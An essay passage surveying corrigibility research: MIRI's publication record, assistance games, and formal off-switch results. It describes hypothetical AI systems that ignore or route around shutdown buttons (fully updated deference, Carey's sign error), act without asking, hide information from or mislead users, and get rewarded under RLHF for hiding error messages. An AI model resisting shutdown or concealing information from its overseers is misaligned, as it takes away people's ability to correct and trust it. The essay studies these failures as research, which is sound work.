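This case comes closer than the others to changing only the subject. MacDermott and Belardinelli were at Imperial College London and Everitt was at DeepMind. They used a notation that the group had already published, and nothing in the abstract would alarm a reviewer. Yet in April 2025, of the twelve papers from 2022 to 2024 on the group's website, only this one was still listed as a preprint. The other eleven had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. MacDermott was a co-author of three of those. One of the three, on forgetful agents, won the best paper award at the conference on rationality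 and knowledge where the short version of *Logical Induction* had appeared.

A paper can go unpublished for many reasons. MacDermott was a student at the time and may have moved on to something else, and no public record shows whether anyone submitted the paper. Still, its not being published is some evidence against the view that MIRI's topics needed only better notation and better-placed authors. *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted MIRI's own decision theory paper, so the topic could be published, but it may have been hard to place at an AI conference.

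### Embedded agents in 2025

More recent papers could test whether the subject is still hard to publish. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) returns to the problem Leike and colleagues addressed nine years earlier. It covers any computable game, including ones the players do not know, and extends reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also came out in 2025.

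It isn't clear that a main-track AI conference has accepted any of the three papers, so we can't use them to judge whether reviewers have become more welcoming. Once its publication history is known, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* would be a good test of whether Google's name is enough to get work on embedded agency into NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### How the cases compare

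In the table, "for" means the case makes the explanation more likely, and "against" means the case makes the explanation less likely. The entries are judgements, and most are based on one or two papers.

| Case | Familiar formalisms and usable algorithms | Framing | Institutions | MIRI's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain-of-truth paper, UAI 2016 | For a familiar question; against the need for a usable algorithm | Weakly for: presented as game theory | For: first author from a university | For: MIRI wrote it for publication, and it got in |
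| *Safely Interruptible Agents*, UAI 2016 | For: results about standard algorithms | Against: discusses superintelligence | Weakly for: DeepMind author | No evidence |
| Everitt's papers, to 2021 | For, though the notation alone was not enough | Weakly for: "AGI" at a workshop, fairness at AAAI | Unclear: his employer changed too | Does not apply |
| *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, 2020 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Does not apply |
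| Chan's bandit paper, rejected in 2018 and accepted for 2019 | For: narrower problem and added theory | Unclear | Mixed: Berkeley's name did not prevent rejection, but the group tried again | Does not apply |
| Decision theories in causal graphs, 2023 | Against: familiar notation, still a preprint | Weakly against: nothing alarming in it | Weakly against: DeepMind and Imperial authors | Does not apply |
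| Embedded agents, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Weakly for: others now publish openly on MIRI's questions |

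## Whether the publishable theories left out the hardest problems

Lawrence Chan's paper passed review once he had removed much of what interested him about it. Review may have had a similar effect on which theories were published. If reviewers prefer problems that are already simplified enough to work on, the theories that reached the big conferences may be the ones that avoided the hardest problems.

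Nate Soares made a related complaint in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges that seemed most central to him. He thought it would be harder to aim a very capable system at any goal at all than to choose the goal. Soares then went through current research proposals in another post to explain why he considered the problem neglected. He worried that a system's abilities might suddenly carry over to new situations while the properties that had kept it safe did not. His complaint was about the whole field, but it can be extended into an argument about conferences:

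1. Reviewers reward problems that authors can state in terms the reviewers already know.
2. Nobody can yet state the hardest alignment problems in such terms.
3. The published theories therefore leave these problems out, usually by assuming that somebody has already solved them.

The cases so far mostly support the claim about reviewers. The rest of the argument depends on what the theories assume and whether the parts they leave out are hard to formalize.

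### What the theories assume

Both theories draw a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. A CIRL robot affects the world only through its list of actions, and nothing in the game can change how it chooses among them. A causal influence diagram puts the same boundary around its decision node. MIRI sees this boundary as part of the problem it calls embedded agency.

In an assistance game, the robot also starts with a correct prior over the human's reward and a correct model of how her behaviour depends on that reward. Causal incentive analysis requires the correct causal graph rather than such a prior.

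Both theories also describe a system that optimises the objective it was given. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting it until it behaves well on the training examples, and a network could do so while pursuing another goal that happens to produce the same behaviour. The theorem that a robot will defer to a human whose reward it is maximising doesn't apply if the robot is maximising something else. This problem is close to what Soares meant by the difficulty of aiming a system at all.

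Every mathematical model makes assumptions, so a model should be judged by how badly things go when one of them fails. Critics of assistance games have focused mainly on the robot's prior.

### Fully updated deference

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes MIRI's main objection to assistance games as an attempt to convince Russell's centre that its preferred agenda won't work. The objection, which Yudkowsky named "fully updated deference", is that the robot in the off-switch game waits for the human because she knows something it does not, so it has no more reason to wait once it has learned everything it can from her.

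Suppose that after months of watching someone, a robot believes an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01. She makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8
- deferring to her: 0.99 × 10 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 10 × 0.05 = 9.4

The robot therefore acts without asking. Suppose it then sees her reach for the switch. She would do this by mistake in 4.95% of cases (0.99 × 0.05) and for good reason in only 0.95% (0.01 × 0.95). The robot concludes that the action still has a 0.84 probability of being good and is worth about 6.8 on average, so it does better to ignore her.

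If the figure of 0.99 is accurate, nothing has gone wrong, because she would be mistaken five times out of six. But a robot with a bad prior would do the same calculation and be just as confident. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, people build an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences instead of its own, and it announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It doesn't know what that colour is, so it is uncertain about human preferences, as the theory requires. But if it gives no weight to the possibility that people don't want the paperclips, it can only take their protests as evidence about the colour. The system in *Corrigibility* that was unsure whether people preferred opiates or stimulants had the same fault.

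The robot may resist being switched off even before it has finished learning. If it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to act alone, it has a reason to stay on until then.

If designers tried to prevent this by making the robot believe that it could not learn any more from her, it would learn nothing from her reaching for the switch and would have no reason to defer. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help, because a robot permanently uncertain between two goals behaves like one whose fixed goal is their average. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could regard its conclusions about its goal as wrong even after considering all the evidence, including people's belief that it was wrong. He left this as an open problem.

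### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how small a mistake could cause this kind of failure. MIRI supported the research.

In his example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows the value of θ and tells the robot what to do. But in one case in ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, so the robot calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky option regardless of the human's orders.

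The disaster happens only when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which is 5% of the time. Even so, the best the human can expect is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05

A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty robot sees no reason to. Carey therefore considers a robot whose code forces it to obey the button. The human can now order the safe option. If the robot is working, it obeys and she gets a reward of 1. If it heads for the risky option instead, she shuts it down and gets 0. Her expected reward rises to 0.9.

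This solution fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the button works. Offering the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Carey also tried a simple version of Armstrong's utility indifference, which gives the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected to gain by continuing. The robot then leaves the button alone if avoiding it would make the robot even slightly worse off, but if it can gain slightly by avoiding the button, perhaps by using the button's parts for something else, it does so and the −50 returns.

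None of this contradicts the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey objected that people need a shutdown button for cases where other safeguards have failed. He wanted a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would stop the robot even if its prior, reward function and list of actions contained errors. He also wanted the robot to have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system within the CIRL framework, so he was not rejecting assistance games altogether.

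Carey also showed that testing the robot's model of the human doesn't catch every error. Smitha Milli and her Berkeley colleagues had proposed that a robot should obey for a trial period and then act independently only if it had predicted the human's choices accurately. He imagines a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and treats them as the same action. When the human chooses the good action, the robot's prediction counts as correct, so it passes the trial and then always takes the bad action.

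### Private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) shows that a robot may avoid the off switch even if it has no faults and the human makes no mistakes. In the game, the robot and the human each have some information that the other lacks.

In their main example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

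| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. If she has version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected value is 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run code for version 1.0 without asking and to ask only about code for version 2.0. She can then infer from being asked that the code is for version 2.0, and the expected value rises to 1.75. The gain comes from cases where she would have refused working code. A perfectly helpful assistant therefore sometimes acts without giving a perfectly rational human the chance to stop it.

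Giving her more information can make this worse. One variant has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one of the two kinds of code without asking. The expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control. Letting the assistant send her a limited message can also make it defer to her less.

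Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the human if she knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can tell her all of it. They also prove that the assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. The second result resembles fully updated deference, but it does not require a mistaken prior.

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that ignores the off switch only when doing so raises the human's payoff could still harm her, because the payoff in the model may not include everything she cares about. They say they don't know how often examples like theirs arise in practice. Their model covers a single decision and assumes that asking the human doesn't itself lower the payoff.

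Most of the authors, including Russell, were at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the paper cites both Carey and the fully updated deference objection. The paper is about a flaw in their own approach, and a conference accepted it to its main track, so they did not have to hide the flaw to get published.

### Wide priors and justified disobedience

The natural reply to the paperclip example is to give the AI a wider prior. Suppose it starts by assigning a one-in-a-million probability to people not wanting paperclips. If people object with the reliability assumed above, each objection multiplies the odds by 19 (0.95/0.05). After five independent objections, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 that people don't want them. If the AI had started at zero, no number of objections would have raised the probability.

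Hadfield-Menell told Filan that anyone studying the worst case should use the broadest set of possible goals they could. He admitted that researchers working on assistance games had paid too little attention to where priors come from. He was especially concerned about features missing from the robot's model. A social media company can measure how much people use its site but not how much they regret using it, and a system whose model doesn't include regret cannot learn that regret matters.

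This reply works in principle, but Carey had already pointed out that no program can reason about every possible world and goal, so designers have to use approximations, each of which could leave out something important.

Russell and his co-authors also deny that a robot should always obey, and their example is the toddler in the self-driving car. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that even an adult passenger might do worse than the car's best guess, because she would first have to work out what was going on. He thought a robot could decide whether to follow its orders if its designers had good reason to believe they had included the relevant features. Otherwise, he thought, it should obey for a long initial period. This is sensible, but designers who have left out a relevant feature are likely to believe they included it.

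Filan then raised the main objection, that a robot would eventually learn all it could from human behaviour and have no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell answered that people's preferences may change, so there may always be more to learn. He added that if the robot's inference was correct and had removed all its uncertainty, people would not need an off switch. But he said it was "quite unclear" what researchers were assuming about such agents, and he thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that come to behave like perfectly rational agents. He thus conceded much of Yudkowsky's point about such agents but denied that anyone has to build one.

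### Finding agents and graphs

The causal incentives group has tried to relax some of its assumptions. *Discovering Agents* uses experiments to look for the agents and the graph, though somebody still has to choose the variables. *Robust agents learn causal world models* drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. The models in *Human Control* also allow for private information, as Garber and colleagues point out.

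It is still hard to tell whether a trained system is pursuing the goal in the diagram. If engineers rewarded the system for predicted clicks, a researcher can draw a utility node for them, but the system may have learned to value something else. Experiments like those in *Discovering Agents* could in principle reveal the difference, if researchers could test the right variables before the system became dangerous.

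### How publication exposed the flaws

Other researchers could find these weaknesses because the original papers stated their assumptions precisely. Carey changed one sign in the reward function, and Garber and colleagues changed what each player could see. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* had already replaced the original model of human error. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, includes Carey's result in its discussion of corrigibility.

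*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes three assumptions of the original game one at a time. One is that the robot makes only one decision. If it instead has 100 rounds and the human tells it to shut down after its first proposal, it learns that the proposal was bad. But it may have a better idea, so it ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of the round, and makes another proposal in the next. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down", so the robot no longer has a reason to ignore a shutdown order.

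Freedman and Gleave then allow the human to make mistakes, which are more likely when the robot's plans are long and complicated. Asking her about one small step at a time would help, but a household robot that asked permission to pick up each mug would be useless. Once the model includes the burden of interrupting her, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. Freedman and Gleave conclude that small, reasonable changes to the model can remove the guarantee. They also note that the robots that disobeyed usually paused or became more cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had rejected.

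*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit on what a robot can learn by watching a person who acts as if it weren't there. Suppose someone who prefers tea always puts the kettle on, while someone who would be just as happy with juice does so half the time. If the robot initially considers the two equally likely, seeing a person put the kettle on raises the probability that she prefers tea to only two thirds. This holds even if she never makes a mistake, because the action suits both preferences. The paper studies a remedy in which the person chooses actions to inform the robot, and the robot interprets them as chosen for that purpose.

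### Whether MIRI's theory did any better

MIRI's own formal work left many of the same problems unsolved. The agents in *Corrigibility* and *Reflective Oracles* perfectly maximise a utility function they are given, and logical inductors make no decisions. *Embedded Agency* offers no formal solution to the boundary problem.

MIRI wrote most of its agent theory without having to satisfy conference reviewers, yet when its researchers wanted to prove something, they made simplifications similar to those in the Berkeley and DeepMind–Oxford papers. This weakens the argument that publication selected for those simplifications. All of these groups may have left out the hardest problems because nobody knew how to solve them. MIRI deserves credit for treating the boundary between agent and world as a central problem when the other groups mostly took it for granted.

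People also disagree about which problems are hardest. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda has about five pages on highly reliable agent design and about three on error tolerance and value specification combined. By that measure, the other groups were working on MIRI's secondary topics. But in a 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Jacob Steinhardt disputed that AI researchers generally recognised reflection as an important problem. More recently, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post about MIRI's pessimism, attributed MIRI's confidence partly to "technical intuitions we developed during our own research", which outsiders cannot check the way Carey could check a theorem.

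The selection argument is more convincing about the kind of humility Yudkowsky wanted. A reader of Freedman and Gleave's post argued that human irrationality does little harm if the robot knows exactly how people are irrational, and that the trouble comes from a wrong model of people or a wrong prior over their values. One of the post's authors agreed that this was a severe problem and thought nobody could eliminate such errors entirely.

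The reader also pointed out that CIRL lets people correct the robot's beliefs about its objective, but not the way it forms those beliefs. Ideally, people could correct the robot at every level. The reader doubted that patching CIRL would achieve this, writing that "we just don't have the right tools to formulate what we want mathematically".

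## What became of assistance games in robotics and cooperative AI research

Researchers with no special interest in superintelligence encountered assistance games because the work was published at general AI conferences. The theory suited roboticists, who wanted machines that people could teach and correct, and researchers studying cooperation, who wanted to know how two agents with the same goal should use what each of them knows. Much of what both groups did with it had little to do with whether people could switch a machine off.

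### Teaching and correcting robots

Roboticists were working on a similar idea before CIRL. In shared control, a person steers a robot arm while the robot guesses which object she is reaching for and helps move the arm to it. *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper from Berkeley, counts studies of this kind from 2013 and 2015 as small assistance games.

CIRL added a human who knows that the robot is learning from her. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues solved a CIRL game using psychologists' models of how people make decisions and reason about one another. They present value alignment as a way to design robots that fit into people's work. A later study of trust between people and robots, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), cites CIRL as the formal definition of value alignment.

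CIRL's advantage depends on whether people teach the robot. In simulations of the cooking game with four recipes, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the human and robot made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human chose informative ingredients. They succeeded about 70% of the time when she cooked as though she were alone, and 40% when she also made mistakes.

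An appendix to the same paper describes a small study in which 12 people each cooked with two virtual robots, one designed to expect teaching and one that used ordinary IRL. The robot and the participant had two turns each, so the participant could not finish the meal alone, and there were between two and five possible recipes. Over all the tasks, the first robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08). It was clearly better only with five recipes, where each robot's score was based on 12 meals. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, but the experimenter had told them which robot was a "student" and which was an "observer", which may have affected their opinions. Many also said they had behaved much the same with both. The paper calls the study "very preliminary", which is more accurate than its later claim that the study provides "strong evidence" for CIRL.

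Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied a more direct kind of teaching. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee too high above a table, and someone pushes it down. Most robots treat the push as a disturbance. They give way, then return to their original path when she lets go, so she has to push again. Losey and colleagues' robot takes the push as evidence that its goal was wrong. It tries to maximise

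θ·φ − λ‖u_h‖²

where φ lists features of the movement, such as the mug's height and tilt, θ gives how much she cares about each, and u_h is the force she applies. Only she knows θ. The second term counts her effort as a cost (λ sets how large), so the ideal robot is one she never has to push. The robot updates its estimate of θ during the task and replans the rest of the movement. If she has pushed it closer to one table, it will also move closer to the next. This is much the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, where the human's intervention tells the robot something about what she wants.

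People find it hard to push a seven-jointed arm precisely. A push meant to lower a mug may also tilt it, and a robot that learned from every part of the push would wrongly learn that the person wanted the mug tilted. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that learns only about the feature most closely related to the push. In two studies, people corrected an arm that started with the wrong goal. Participants in the first study taught it the task and preferred robots that learned from being pushed. The second study compared learning from the whole push with learning about one feature at a time. Losey and colleagues conclude that learning from corrections improves both performance and users' satisfaction. In simulations, their fast method did almost as well as a fuller solution that they had to calculate in advance.

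### Cooperation with private information

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* was written for the 2020 workshop where *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* appeared. It proposed making cooperation among machines, people or both a research subject in its own right, and listed understanding, communication, commitments and institutions as important capabilities. Assistance games are a convenient way to study the first two. Because the players share a reward, neither has any reason to break a promise, and they fail only if they lack information or ability.

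In CIRL, both players can see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of it and asked whether a perfectly helpful assistant would ever hide something from the human. CHAI and a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon collaborated on the paper, which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published in 2025.

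In Emmons and colleagues' first example, the best assistant reveals its own failures, which is reassuring. An assistant installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on before installing the software, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Earlier work had shown that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages.

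But a helpful assistant may also hide things. Suppose someone asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software, and it has no way to tell her, so its best option is to leave out the incompatible versions. Each removal takes information away from her, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not reduce the person's information, though individual actions may have to. If the assistant can send unlimited messages, or knows nothing that the person does not, it never needs to hide anything. They acknowledge that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

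An assistant may also interfere to find out what someone wants. In another example, a user is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. She cares much more about whether a computer has graphics chips than about how these two differ. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, it can learn her main preference from her choice and use it in later decisions. Most people would call that deception. Emmons and colleagues call it "interference" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can allow for it and still assign the right probabilities, though with less certainty. Few users know their assistant's policy that well. The incentive disappears if the user can tell the assistant what she prefers.

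People's mistakes give the assistant another reason to hide information. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal chances. A full manual gives the exact value, while a summary says only which setting is better, so that its expected value is 4. The human is more likely to choose correctly when the difference is larger, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)) for a difference of d. Her expected reward is then:

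- with the summary: 4 × 0.982 = 3.93
- with the manual: ½ × (1 × 0.731) + ½ × (7 × 0.999) = 3.86

The summary is slightly better because she makes many of her mistakes when she knows little is at stake. This result depends on the model of error. A real person might do better with the manual, or might not read it.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products. The human had one piece of information about each product, and the assistant had a different piece about two of them. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her, even though it had less information than she did. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products did more harm than good. Garber and colleagues had found a similar conflict between helping people and leaving them in control of an off switch. In practice, it would be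 hard to tell an assistant that hides things for the user's benefit from one that hides them for worse reasons. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant has interfered and letting them override it.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero*, also published at ICML in 2025, tackled a much larger problem than the tiny examples so far. Its eight authors, all at Berkeley, include Russell and Dragan. They made a simplified version of Minecraft in which a human and an assistant build a house together from a plan only the human can see. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, counting air. Both players gain 1 point for correctly placing or removing a block and lose 1 for a mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

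The coordinator from the original CIRL paper would be impractical here, because each of its instructions to the human would need an entry for every possible house. The researchers instead fixed a model of how the human behaves, which reduces the assistant's problem to an ordinary POMDP. They first trained the assistant with PPO, a popular algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, but it learned to build almost nothing. Most of its early blocks were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the human's actions, so the clearest pattern in its training was that placing blocks lowered the reward.

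After much tuning, an assistant trained with PPO built about 7% of the house. One of the changes, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, raised a small version of the problem that assistance games were meant to solve. The researchers warn in a footnote that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

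Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The assistant doesn't know the plan of the house or what the human will do next, so a neural network learns to predict both. The method works as follows:

1. The network looks at everything the two players have done. For each position in the building space, it estimates the probability that each kind of block belongs there. It also estimates the probability of each possible next action by the human.
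2. The search tries an action for the assistant, draws an action for the human from the predictions, and works out what the world would look like afterwards.
3. It calculates the expected reward from the predicted plan. If a block has a 0.8 chance of being right, placing it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the chance is 0.4, placing it is worth −0.2, and waiting for more evidence may be better.
4. After many simulated futures, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often. The network then trains on the results, which improves the next search.

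In tests, a simulated human working alone completed 71% of the house in 200 actions. With the new assistant, the pair completed 80%, the human needed 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the method's advantage over PPO did not come from extra computing time during play.

The researchers also compared eight models of the human, because an assistant trained with an unrealistic partner may not help a real one. Models of near-perfect play finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The original theorems assumed that the human plays rationally, but assistants trained with these near-perfect models performed worst. Models that only imitated recordings of five people were too slow. The best models combined imitation with some planning.

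For comparison, the researchers trained two other assistants with methods used for language models. One learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the plan, much like code autocomplete. The other was the first assistant with further training to imitate an expert human assistant. The table gives results with the best simulated human and ratings from a study with 16 participants.

| Assistant | Human actions in simulation | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness, rated by participants (out of 5) |
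|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | None | Does not apply |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | Not tested |
| Copying an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| Assistance game | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert, in random order. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If the assistant had made the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

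This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. It doesn't show that they are better than RLHF, the method they might replace according to the paper, because the researchers didn't compare them with a full RLHF assistant. The researchers argue that people would find it hard to judge single actions in Minecraft, since more than half of an assistant's actions are just movements. The participants also had a plan to follow, so they always knew exactly what they wanted.

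### Before and after large language models

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) dropped the assumption that the person already knows what she likes. She has to learn it by trying options, and the robot sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them. The paper found that people who choose better alone aren't always easier to help. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one may do poorly alone, but the robot can infer from her next choice how the last one turned out.

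Seven years later, Chan recalled that the most impressive AI systems at the time were game-playing programs like AlphaGo, which could not predict what people wanted in any coherent way. Chan also described a naive plan for alignment, which was to collect a huge record of human behaviour, use IRL to infer human values from it, and train an AI to maximise them. People knew this plan had many faults, and CIRL was an attempt to fix some of them. Chan's paper went online in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model.

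By 2022, RLHF had become the default. Chan sees it as a much cruder relative of what he and the CIRL researchers had proposed, since no human acts alongside the AI and the method doesn't explicitly represent people's uncertainty about their own preferences. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory. He thinks nobody in AI safety really built on his paper. He says it mainly affected him, by teaching him how to do research and probably helping him get into graduate school.

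At least one small follow-up appeared, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), which lets the robot see how much each option's rewards vary. The Minecraft assistant shows that Chan's point about complicated settings is now too strong, but he still seems to be right about language models. *AssistanceZero* calls assistance games a "poorly studied method for training AI assistants" and leaves their use in chatbots to future work.

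It proposes treating each message as an action and a written task description as the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so that the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. Training over whole conversations would also give the assistant a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. However, the designers would still have to choose the tasks and the model of the user, and critics have long worried that assumptions like these could be wrong.

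No AI developer seems to have reported training a deployed system explicitly as the solution to an assistance game. However, Emmons and colleagues write that RLHF can be seen as an algorithm for solving such games. In this looser sense, many chatbots already use assistance games, but without the explicit uncertainty about the user's goals that was supposed to make the robot defer.

### How much of the safety motive survived

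Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted systems that were helpful and posed no unwarranted risks. The later experiments mostly measured helpfulness, by counting correct meals, completed houses and satisfied users. The robot arm that learns from a push accepts correction, but there was no concern that it would resist.

The safety motive is easier to find in the newer theory. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists five recent papers. Two of them, the Minecraft paper and the one on observation interference, name assistance games in their titles. Both discuss deceptive AI as a reason for the work, but neither studies shutdown. Their assistants are defined to share the human's goals, so neither paper examines a system with the wrong goal. Two papers are far too few to estimate a proportion, and choosing by title misses Garber and colleagues'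 off-switch paper and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, which show that some researchers still use assistance games to study control.

The Minecraft paper mentions superintelligent systems only in its closing impact statement, where it cites Russell's argument that assistance games could be central to controlling them. Both of the theory's audiences helped fund the work, Open Philanthropy through its grant to CHAI and the US National Science Foundation through a grant to Dragan for human-centred computing.
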